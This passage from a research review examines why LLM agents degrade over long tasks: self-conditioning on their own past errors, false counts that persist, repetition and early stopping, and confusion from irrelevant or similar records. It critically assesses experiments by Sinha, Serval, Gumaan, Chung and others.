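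Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the sequences went on. The growing context might explain this, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and must have been almost equal in length, so length can't explain differences in accuracy between them.

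When the whole history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers in the history. They named this additional loss self-conditioning.

Larger models performed better over long tasks but still showed self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell consistently as the error rate in the history rose. To save money, the researchers tested each of these models on only 20 to 50 sequences, so the size of the effect is less certain for them.

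According to the researchers, this happens because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another. The same ability is useful when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate. Larger models are generally better at continuing patterns, which may be why size did not help here.

The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may weaken thinking models' tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each new turn may have depended less on the old ones. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

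Gemma3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still did worse when the history contained more errors, so written reasoning alone did not prevent the decline. However, those histories included invented reasoning as well as invented answers, because the models stopped reasoning if their past turns contained none. This makes the comparison with the thinking models only approximate.

To estimate roughly how often self-conditioning occurs in ordinary work rather than artificial sums, Sinha and colleagues examined failed agent runs that another group had annotated. The runs came from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants; ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They looked for annotations that described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. They judged about 20% of the GAIA failures, 48% of the ALFWorld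 failures and 33% of the WebShop failures to be similar to self-conditioning.

They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks. The estimate also covers only failures, so it leaves out cases where an agent made an early mistake and recovered. The category is also broader than poisoning. In the WebShop example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, which may have been repetition without any false statement. The ALFWorld example fits better. An early memory entry set a precedent, and every later entry left out details such as which objects the agent had visited. The percentages therefore aren't rates of context poisoning.

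### A false count that persisted

Self-conditioning concerns new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested what happens to an old one by planting a single false number. The model processed a ledger, receiving one record per message, each with a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token. It replied with one line giving the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If a code had already appeared, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate. The model's replies stayed in the history.

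The tests used Qwen3 8B with thinking switched off. In 20 undisturbed runs of 400 steps each, the model made no counting errors. Serval repeated the runs on a different machine and again found none.

In each of 20 further runs, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's replies shortly after step 100, before the reply entered the history. A reply of 101, for example, became 111. Everything else stayed the same. In all 20 runs the model counted on from the false number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly 10 too high. The 95% confidence interval for the share of runs with this result is 83% to 100%.

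Serval then ran the same 20 sequences with a short reminder of the last valid count before each later message. All 20 returned to the true count, usually at the next step and always within two steps. The model could therefore use the correct count when given it, but did not recover it on its own.

The false count persisted although the harness had removed nothing. The model still had about 100 correct lines in its history, including the sudden jump of 10, and all the records it needed for a recount. But as Serval points out, the task asked the model to carry the previous value forward. Adding 1 to the last number is also a sensible way to count, and a person filling in a ledger might do the same. Serval doesn't claim to know whether the model treated its last reply as authoritative, followed a rule of adding 1, or just continued a pattern.

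The reminder also came before every message from a program that knew the true count, an advantage few agents have. In a related experiment with irrelevant text before each message, a single reminder often failed to restore the count permanently. Some agents do have a comparable source of truth. For the agent repairing a date parser, a new test result can show that the bug isn't gone, but it won't necessarily show that the bug is in the configuration file.

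### New errors and surviving errors

A short running sum illustrates the difference between Sinha and colleagues' finding and Serval's. Suppose a model has to add 88, −31, −64 and −32, and makes one mistake on the second turn.

| Turn | Number to add | True total | Model's total | Is the update correct? | Is the total true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −31 | 57 | 67 | No | Yes, until this slip; now no |
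| 3 | −64 | −7 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −32 | −39 | −29 | Yes | No |

Sinha and colleagues score whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. By their measure, this model made one error in four turns. Serval checks whether the current value is true, and by that standard the model was wrong three times. The 20 runs with a falsified counter would have had no errors after the planted one on Sinha and colleagues' measure, because the model kept adding 1 correctly.

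If each step an agent takes has the same probability r of correcting an existing false statement, the statement survives n steps with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 5%, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 steps and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. When r is zero, it survives for the rest of the run.

Self-conditioning means that errors in the history raise e. Serval's experiment gives evidence about r. For the counter, both r and e were close to zero. An agent like this would look highly reliable until its first mistake and be wrong from then on. An agent with a high e and a high r would make many errors but rarely stay with any of them.

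Poisoning in Breunig's sense requires a particular error to survive and influence later steps, so it depends more on r. Sinha and colleagues show that false text in the context can cause harm, but the new errors need not repeat the old ones or build on them. For example, a model that reads 20 wrong totals and then makes an unrelated mistake is self-conditioning, even though the mistake doesn't depend on any particular total.

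A rising error rate doesn't prove self-conditioning either. In Serval's undisturbed runs, the rate of first mistakes in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history. On one machine, there were 3 mistakes in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it, and the result on the other machine was similar. The counts are small, and the duplicates separated by the longest gaps could occur only late in a run, but the results suggest that a model can get worse over a long task without any earlier mistake to imitate.

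### Why a thinking model was still poisoned

Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, but Google reports that false statements misled Gemini 2.5 Pro for long stretches of the game. These findings are compatible because the Qwen3 result concerns the rate of new arithmetic errors, while Google describes how particular false statements persisted. It is still surprising that a model that reasons before every action did not detect that its goal was impossible.

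One plausible explanation, inferred from the two designs, is that summaries had replaced the evidence the model needed to check its beliefs. Neither Google nor Sinha and colleagues tested this. The context is the model's only record of earlier steps, so it has to carry enough information about the current state and the history, as Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg note in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

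In the running-sum task, the dictionary and all the earlier words stayed in the context, so a thinking model could ignore its previous total and add up the whole list again. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning of the Qwen3 models and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers, which would fit with adding the list afresh. (Their definition of accuracy does not make clear how they scored a model that replaced a false total with the true one.) Models without thinking had little chance of doing the same, because even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six values in one turn when they had to answer directly.

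Now suppose the harness replaced the first 60 turns with a summary that gave the total as 412 instead of 402. The model could not work out the true total, because the original text would be gone. The Pokémon harness did something similar every 100 turns. If a summary recorded that a guard wanted TEA but left out the conversation with the guard, the model could not reread that conversation. Compressing the history again at turn 1,000 might have removed the remaining clues.

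Google reported that misinformation collected in the goals and the summary, which fits this explanation in one respect. The fabrications described in *When Errors Become Narratives* also support it, because unlabelled summaries contributed to them. The paper's proposed remedies include labels that rank sources by credibility. These would help a model treat a summary more cautiously than a fresh observation, but they can't restore missing evidence.

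Lost evidence can explain only some kinds of error in the Pokémon agent. The model continued to receive the game's memory data and the map, so it should have been able to correct a false belief about its location or about which tiles it had explored. Lost evidence better explains false beliefs about past events, such as what a character had said or which attempts had failed. It can't explain a fixation that began and continued within the same 100 turns, because the actions were still in the context. Google doesn't report when the episodes began or how long each lasted.

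A falsehood can also persist when the evidence against it is still in the context. Serval's model kept the wrong count even though its whole history was intact. That model was small and had thinking switched off, so it may have been unable to use the evidence, but the result shows that keeping the original text isn't always enough. The true reminder worked because it stated the answer in a form the model could use immediately.

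The model's training may explain the TEA episode better than its summaries do. A model that recalls the wrong version of the game can reason carefully and still reach the same wrong conclusion each time. The prompt for the second run told the model to disregard what it knew. This appeared to work, which is some evidence that the summaries were not the only cause.

An error can also persist through a model's reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into partly written reasoning and let the model continue. They classified the outcomes first with fixed rules and then with corrections from a judge.

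| Outcome | Fixed rules | With the judge's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The error led to a wrong answer | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| The model corrected the error | 18.3% | 26.9% |
| The model reached the right answer without correcting the error | 38.7% | 45.3% |

The inserted error damaged the answer in a substantial minority of cases. This experiment tested an error within the reasoning for a single answer, whereas the Qwen3 models received false answers from earlier turns and started their reasoning afresh. A false goal in the Pokémon agent's context could act in both ways, because the model read it as text from an earlier turn and might then copy it into its new reasoning as a premise.

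The role of the false text may also matter. A model computing a running sum can ignore its earlier answers if it can add up the values again. An agent playing a long game can't ignore its goals as easily, because it uses them to decide what to do next. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have relied on false goals, even when the context contained evidence against them, because the harness presented them as goals.

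A version of the running-sum task could help separate these explanations. A thinking model would receive a summary with a false total, with the original words either kept in the context or removed. Only the first condition would be informative, because the model could not recover the true total without the words. If the model recomputed the total when it had the words, lost evidence would be a strong explanation for persistent falsehoods. If it continued from the false summary, the summary's apparent authority would be a more likely cause.

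## Context distraction and the repetition of past actions

Breunig defines context distraction as a model with a long context relying too heavily on its history and neglecting what it learned in training. An agent could do either without the other, so each needs its own evidence. Agents do repeat themselves, but with short histories as well as long ones. In one controlled test, a model repeated a tool call far more often when the record of that call was missing. The claim that models neglect their training has less support. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, trained knowledge gained influence as the context grew.

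### The observation behind the first claim

The first claim comes from Google's anecdotal observation that the Pokémon agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Repetition isn't always a fault, since a player may have to walk the same corridor many times. The agent also reached contexts this long only after a lot of play, so a harder part of the game or a false goal could have caused the repetition, rather than the length of the context.

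The harness's regular summaries may also explain the repetition. If a summary left out a failed attempt, the agent had no reason not to repeat it. Google also reports that the model found routes through mazes with very long text descriptions, which means that long inputs did not always prevent it from solving new problems. A long record of past play may affect a model differently from a long description of a maze.

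### How a model continues a pattern

Some components of a language model specialise in copying from the context. One kind, called an induction head, finds an earlier place in the context where the current text appeared and raises the probability of whatever came next there. Suppose the agent repairing the date parser has been through 40 cycles of editing the time-zone code, running the tests and reading a failure log. A time-zone edit followed every earlier log, so an induction head makes another one more likely after the latest log.

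Other components work against copying, so this mechanism alone doesn't settle whether an agent will repeat itself. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the net effect in six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item contained a goal, some successful steps and a call that was bound to fail, for instance because it lacked a required argument. Gumaan compared the probability of that call before the attempt with its probability after the harness had recorded the call and its error message:

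corrective gain = ln(probability before) − ln(probability after)

If the model learns from the failure, the failed call becomes less likely and the gain is positive. The gain was negative in all six models. It was about −1.03 per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To test whether the models had misread the error, Gumaan replaced the message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The failed call still became more likely, and this copying effect accounted for 83% of the total effect. The error message itself made little difference, slightly raising the chance of repetition for tool calls and slightly lowering it for program repair.

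These models are much smaller than those used in current agents, and larger ones may well make better use of an error message. Gumaan also made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models rarely favoured them at first and the calls' probability had plenty of room to rise. But a single recorded failure was enough to produce the effect, so a model can start copying without a long history.

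### Repetition when the record is missing

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call repeated with the same arguments and the same result, so that it adds no information. They tested Qwen3 8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through many tool calls. With the full history in its context, the model looped in 29.0% of runs, even though the runs averaged only 12 steps. The share rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

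Shortening the history increased repetition, which suggests that a long history was not the main cause. To find out why repetition increased, the researchers took 300 histories that each ended just before the model chose an action, and made a second version of each without the latest tool call and its result. They sampled eight actions from every version. The model repeated the latest call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when they were removed.

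This seems to conflict with Gumaan's finding that recording a call made repetition more likely. The results probably differ because Gumaan used calls that the models would seldom have made by themselves, whereas Chen and colleagues used calls that Qwen3 8B had just chosen. Without a record of its call, the model is in much the same situation as before and tends to make the same choice. Gumaan also found that deleting failed attempts from the history multiplied exact repeats by 2.6.

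Missing records of past calls don't explain every loop, because in 25.2% of the summarised runs Qwen3 8B repeated a call that its context still contained word for word.

It is also unclear how much harm loops do. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. But an agent that can't solve a task has more time to repeat itself, so a loop may be a symptom of failure. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to avoid loops, which cut the share of runs containing one from 57.3% to 6.1% but raised success only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Similar training of Qwen3 32B cut the share from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops may do more harm when the model could otherwise finish the task.

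A direct test of whether a repetitive history leads an agent to repeat itself would vary how similar the past actions are to one another while keeping the number of tokens fixed. None of the studies discussed here does this. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) comes fairly close. The researchers removed the list of past results from an agent's prompt but still let it learn from those results through a statistical tool. Without the list, the agent's choices stayed less close to earlier ones, but the effect on its performance varied greatly between datasets. Removing the list also shortened the prompt, so the number of tokens was not fixed.

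*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that moderate noise in a model's observations correlated with fewer repeated action sequences and more frequent success at opening a mechanical lockbox. The noise may have helped by breaking up the pattern in the history, or in some other way.

### Agents that stop too early

*LOCA-bench* makes the context longer while keeping the wording of the task the same. It adapts 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. Each task has environments of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, measured by the tool output an agent would need to read. Each task also has five random versions at each size, which gives 75 test cases per size. A program checks whether the agent left the files and databases in the correct final state.

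| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
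| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Every model's performance declined steeply, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A larger environment also gives the agent more work, such as more exams to look up, so ordinary mistakes compound.

For most models, the number of tool calls levelled off at around 96,000 tokens, whereas it should have kept climbing if long histories made agents repeat their actions. GPT-5.2 made an average of 45.5 calls at that length and 42.4 at 256,000 tokens, although it had nearly three times as much to read. In one run, an agent had to find all the products in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. It should have repeated its last action with the next page number. The researchers give examples of early stopping but don't report how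 often it happened, so the plateau in tool calls is better evidence that it was common.

Claude Opus 4.5's tool use did not level off. In the 256,000-token environment, it made 93.9 calls on average and retrieved 1.54 million tokens of tool output, six times the size of the environment. The researchers attribute this largely to the model's context window of 200,000 tokens. When the context overflowed, the harness dropped the oldest text, and the model had to fetch it again. As in CodeGym, much of the repetition seems to come from losing part of the history.

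Stopping early could still count as distraction, on the grounds that a long list of products drew the model's attention away from the instruction to find them all. The term would then cover both repeating an action too often and not repeating it enough, so it would no longer predict what an agent will do. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) found both search loops and premature stopping in agents trained to search the web. One mix of training data produced fewer loops than similar training runs but the highest rate of premature stopping. Which failure an agent shows may therefore depend heavily on its training.

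### Web agents with long histories

Loops were much more prominent in a study of agents that use live websites. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, split each of 56 tasks into two parts. After the agent had finished the first part, they added records of unrelated tasks to its history until it totalled 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They then asked for the second part in words that made sense only in light of the first. For example, an agent that had found cheap household items on IKEA's website then had to add the first three to its favourites.

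Success fell from 44.4% without the added history to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens for GPT-4.1, and from 46.2% to 21.2% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers summarise the result as a fall from 40–50% to less than 10%, which is accurate for GPT-4.1 but not for o4-mini. The table combines the outcomes for all lengths. Runs in the "loop" and "slow progress" columns ended at the step limit.

| Model | Success | Loop | Slow progress | Stopped too early |
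|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 | 27.0% | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% |

Looping was not closely related to failure. The two models that looped most, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, had the lowest and highest success rates. The mix of errors also showed no clear trend with length, although distraction should produce more loops as the history grows.

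Chung and colleagues separately counted how often the agent failed to return to the right website. This happened in 72.0% of runs for GPT-4.1, 48.0% for Claude 3.7, 40.9% for o4-mini and 40.0% for Llama 4, and it was the most common outcome for the first three. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites the study as evidence that agents lose their objective and loop "rather than" failing at retrieval. The counts don't support that contrast. The two problems also overlap, because an agent can loop on the wrong website.

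Agents that didn't return usually carried on with the last unrelated task in their history. One had to find the English Premier League standings but kept trying to create a SoundCloud playlist, which required an account. This is probably the best evidence for the first claim, since the agent followed its recent history instead of its instruction. However, the researchers had deliberately made the new instruction vague. They had also left the browser on the last page of the unrelated task, which may also have led the agent to continue that task.

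Some agents may also have continued a loop that was already in the history they were given. One of these added histories showed an agent stuck on a page with a pop-up it couldn't close. The agent under test still went back to IKEA's website, so agents don't always continue such a loop.

The system prompt told the agents not to repeat the previous step's action and to try to break out of any loop, but many looped anyway. Gumaan similarly found that telling a model not to repeat a failed call did not make repetition less likely.

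### Whether breakdowns coincide with a full memory

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages. At each step the agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes. Every model had runs that broke down. Typically, an agent assumed that an order had arrived, failed to restock the machine and then pursued an imaginary problem.

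Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped making sales with the day its history reached the limit, averaging both over five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling items for 51 days after its history was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its history filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, and the researchers conclude that growing input can't be the only cause of the breakdowns.

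That correlation is a fragile basis for the conclusion because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but would not have filled its memory until day 111. Without that model, the correlation between the published averages is 0.81. The higher correlation doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns either. An agent that lets more simulated days pass between messages will fill its memory and break down on later dates, even if the two are unrelated. Counting messages instead of days would have avoided this problem.

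Distraction could still cause a breakdown long after the history reaches its maximum length, because the history stays at that length from then on. In a separate comparison of memory limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memories. This is consistent with the idea that longer histories hurt performance, but results varied widely between runs, and each setting had only five runs.

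The individual runs are more informative about repetition. In one, o3-mini began to write its tool calls as ordinary text, so they had no effect. For about 1,300 messages, it kept writing that it would move on to the next day, and the harness kept sending the same reminder to use its tools. A history full of near-identical messages gives a model a clear pattern to continue, and this history never exceeded 30,000 tokens. Nobody tested whether the model would have recovered with those messages removed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may be less prone to this.

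### What happens to trained knowledge

The second claim implies that a longer context weakens the influence of parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested this influence in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Harnessing the Unseen*, 2026). For each model, they collected 300 questions that it consistently answered the same way without supporting text. They then gave the model a passage supporting either its usual answer or a different one, and added varying amounts of irrelevant text.

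Most answers followed the passage, but when it contradicted a model's training, the model gave its trained answer more often as the context grew. The trend was clearer in Llama, tested up to about 120,000 tokens, than in Mistral, tested up to about 30,000. Models also followed the passage more reliably when it agreed with their training, by up to 10 points for Llama in long contexts.

This is the opposite of what the definition predicts. A plausible explanation is that the model relies more on what it learned in training only because irrelevant text makes the passage harder to find or use.

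Another experiment by Fu and colleagues gives the definition some support. They applied STRING, a method that helps a model use distant text by changing how it represents positions. STRING improved answers when the context contained the right information, but made them worse when the context was irrelevant or misleading and the model knew the answer from training. A model that is better at using long contexts may therefore be more likely to neglect what it learned in training, so newer models could fit Breunig's definition better.

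The researchers also wrote questions that required both kinds of knowledge, such as what the person who wrote *The Stranger* likes best. The model has to recall that Albert Camus wrote it, then find the sentence about him in the context. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.7% when the context contained no similar sentences about other people, and 74.4% when it contained three. It scored 98.8% with three such sentences on an ordinary search test that needed no recall, so it seems to have had difficulty applying knowledge it possessed. Larger models don't necessarily share this problem, as Qwen2.5 72B scored 98.9% on the recall questions with three similar sentences. The scores are averages over many context lengths, so they don't show whether the difficulty grows with length.

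None of these tests involved an agent. They were about facts, such as an author's name, whereas an agent mostly needs general methods from its training, such as checking the configuration when repeated edits fail. The added text also did not include the model's own actions, so the model had no pattern of behaviour to continue. Fu and colleagues therefore provide evidence against the general claim that long contexts displace trained knowledge, but an agent's own history could still have that effect.

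To test this, a researcher could stop the date-parser agent after 200 steps and request a new diagnosis, once with the full history and once with only the current files and the latest test log. The researcher could pad the second prompt with blank text to match the length of the first. If removing the history made the model much more likely to suggest checking the configuration, the history was probably keeping the model from using knowledge it has.

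## Context confusion from irrelevant text and surplus tools

Experiments show that unnecessary text can make a model's answers worse, as the idea of context confusion implies. A few stray sentences can lower accuracy, and records that closely resemble the right one may lower it even when the prompt stays the same length. The evidence that too many tools cause agents to fail is weaker. The studies behind this claim changed several things at once, and Breunig's summaries of two of them contain mistakes.

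### What counts as superfluous

Suppose the agent repairing the date parser needs to know how the live server writes dates, and the answer is in that server's configuration file. Other material in the context can be unnecessary for this step in different ways.

| Kind of material | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Minutes of a meeting about office parking | A stray date from the minutes gets into the answer |
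| Related but unneeded | The manual for the date library | The agent edits library calls that already work |
| Deceptively similar | The test server's configuration file, with a different date format | The agent copies the wrong format |

An agent often can't sort material this way in advance. If the bug turned out to be a wrong call to the date library, the agent would need the manual. Researchers avoid this problem with questions whose answers are known, so they can check that the added text doesn't change the answer.

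Breunig's definition also requires the model to use the superfluous material. This use is easy to see if the agent copies the test server's format into the parser. But irrelevant text can also make a model's answer worse without any of that text appearing in the answer, and then it is unclear whether the model "used" it.

### Stray sentences in short problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the effect of irrelevant text in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added irrelevant information to school maths problems to create GSM-IC. Here is an invented problem of the same type: "A bakery sells 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon. The baker's sister is 31 years old. How many rolls does the bakery sell?" The answer is 42, but a model that also adds the sister's age would answer 73.

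The irrelevant information sharply lowered the accuracy of the models tested. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. Because that instruction helped, it seems the models could sometimes recognise the irrelevant sentence but used it anyway, perhaps because school maths problems seldom contain numbers that don't matter. These were models from early 2023, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

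In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gained more control by generating each problem from a graph of its reasoning steps, which let them insert distractors at precise points. The distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and the accuracy of their arithmetic. The effect on arithmetic suggests that irrelevant text can disturb even a calculation the model has set up correctly, which is harder to explain as the model picking up the wrong number. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

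A few irrelevant sentences are enough to confuse a small model. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma 2 9B short prompts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked, in separate questions, whether the bank was a geographical feature and whether it was a financial institution. The model scored a point only if it answered both questions correctly, so always saying yes would score zero and random guessing would score 25%. Adding up to five random sentences from Wikipedia sharply reduced accuracy, both on words with two meanings and in similar tests about renamed capital cities and the gender of people in various professions.

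Five sentences make a prompt only slightly longer, so the length effects that Du and colleagues measured over thousands of tokens are unlikely to explain this. Lepori and colleagues also tested this more directly. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own attention, and they blocked attention to the distractor sentences in a few layers at a time. Blocking it in the early layers raised accuracy. The sentences still took up the same positions in the prompt, so the benefit came from removing their influence and not from shortening the text.

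Lepori and colleagues propose that two processes run in parallel. The model begins to prepare its answer while some layers are still working out that "bank" means a riverbank. Distractors delay the work on meaning, so the answer sometimes relies on an unfinished interpretation. The researchers designed these prompts to stress models and ran the blocking test on cases where the model was right about half the time, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about how often it causes trouble in practice.

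### How a word in the context becomes more likely

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found an even simpler effect, which they call contextual entrainment. A model becomes more likely to write any token that appears anywhere in its context. Unlike copying by induction heads, this doesn't require an earlier sequence to start again.

The researchers asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models questions with known answers, such as what colour the inside of a mango is, and put a short context before each question.

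| Type of context | Example | Token that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Related | Bananas are white on the inside | "white" |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | "Ottawa" |
| Random | The single word "Promotion" | "Promotion" |
| False | Bananas are green on the inside | "green" |

The probability of the token from the context rose in every condition, even when the context was a single random word, and it could rise 10-fold to 100-fold. But these tokens typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so even a 100-fold increase would leave them at 10% or less, which would rarely change a confident answer. Entrainment matters more when the model is unsure or when the context makes a plausible wrong answer more likely. For instance, mentioning Asia before asking which continent Greece is on can mislead Llama 3.1 8B.

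Some of the related text helped. Without any context, Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". They shifted to "Spanish" and similar words after a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian. A search engine would count that sentence as irrelevant because it doesn't contain the answer, but it shows the model that the answer should be the name of a language. An agent that deleted everything not directly relevant to its task could lose hints like this.

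False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". An error in an agent's context might therefore affect unrelated steps. This would count as confusion even if the agent never referred to the error again.

Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to between 3% and 10% of the models' attention heads. When they set the output of these heads to zero, the models answered much as they would have without the context. This is good evidence that these heads cause entrainment, but the experiment measured only the next token after a one-line prompt. An agent's context contains the names of all its available tools, so entrainment should raise the probability of the right tool as well as the wrong ones. Entrainment alone therefore can't explain why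 an agent chooses the wrong tool.

### Competition between similar records

A more serious threat is text that looks like the right answer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, each record in the context gets a score for how well it matches the question, and the model gives more attention to records with higher scores. A single distractor can make the model fail if it scores high enough to take attention away from the right record, even if distractors score low on average. This becomes more likely as the number of distractors grows. The paper calls this "context poisoning", but Breunig would call it confusion.

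Their theorem makes several assumptions. The right record's score is never higher than γ. The N distractors have independent scores that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A temperature τ controls how sharply attention favours high scores. If the right record receives less than a share ρ of the attention, the model answers correctly with probability at most a₀, which could be the rate for guessing. Then

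accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(b/σ)ᴺ, where b = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The proof uses the fact that if even one distractor scores b or more, the right record's share of attention is at most ρ. The model can therefore use the right record properly only if all N distractors score below b. Each does so with probability Φ(b/σ), and their scores are independent, so all N do so with probability Φ(b/σ)ᴺ.

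For example, let σ = 1, γ = 3 and a₀ = 0.25, and suppose the right record needs half the attention. Then ρ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and b = 3. Each distractor scores below 3 with probability 0.99865. With 100 distractors, the probability that all score below 3 is 0.99865¹⁰⁰, or 87%, so accuracy is at most 91%. With 1,000 distractors, that probability is 26% and accuracy is at most 44%.

The researchers emphasise that no fixed advantage for the right record can withstand an unlimited number of distractors. But under the formula, the score needed to maintain a given accuracy grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N, so a model that became somewhat better at telling records apart could cope with many more of them. In the example, raising γ from 3 to about 3.64 would keep the limit at 91% with 1,000 distractors instead of 100.

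The paper's first experiment doesn't test the theorem very well. The researchers hid a fact among sentences from a novel, along with several decoys that gave different values in the same wording, and asked GPT-4o for the right value. It answered correctly in all 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 trials each with 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys, so the model did confuse similar records. But the drop was only two trials out of 10, and the added text seems to have been mostly ordinary prose, not more decoys. The fitted curve also levels off at an a₀ of 0.777. In the theorem, a₀ is the accuracy of a model that has failed to use the right record, and a model guessing among several values would be right much less often than 77.7% of the time.

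Their second experiment is more useful because it kept prompt length fixed. Each prompt was about 20,000 tokens long and contained 300 records, one of which answered the question. The researchers varied only the other records.

| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject, different attribute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
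| Same format, different person or thing | 88.9% | 96.7% | about 85% |
| Similar name (same surname) | 100% | 98.3% | about 89% |

Neither unrelated text nor text on the same subject did measurable harm. Records in the same format as the right one did the most harm, which supports the idea that resemblance matters more than length. Surprisingly, similar names caused less trouble than identical formats. The researchers suggest that the first name was still enough to tell the records apart, but they didn't test this.

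These differences are small, and only Claude's 11.1-point drop was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2 points). The Gemma figures are especially unreliable because the service hosting the model rejected 96% of the requests. Finding one record among 300 is also easier than most agent tasks. Still, the result agrees with Chroma's finding that even one distractor can lower accuracy.

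### Irrelevant text and a simple count

Serval tested irrelevant text over hundreds of steps, using the same ledger and small model as in the experiment with a falsified counter. Before each new record, the harness inserted a block of unrelated operational prose and made-up codes. The count went wrong in all 20 runs of 400 steps, and in none of the 20 runs without the block. Serval got the same result on a second machine. The count seldom recovered, and on one machine 63% of all lines had a wrong number.

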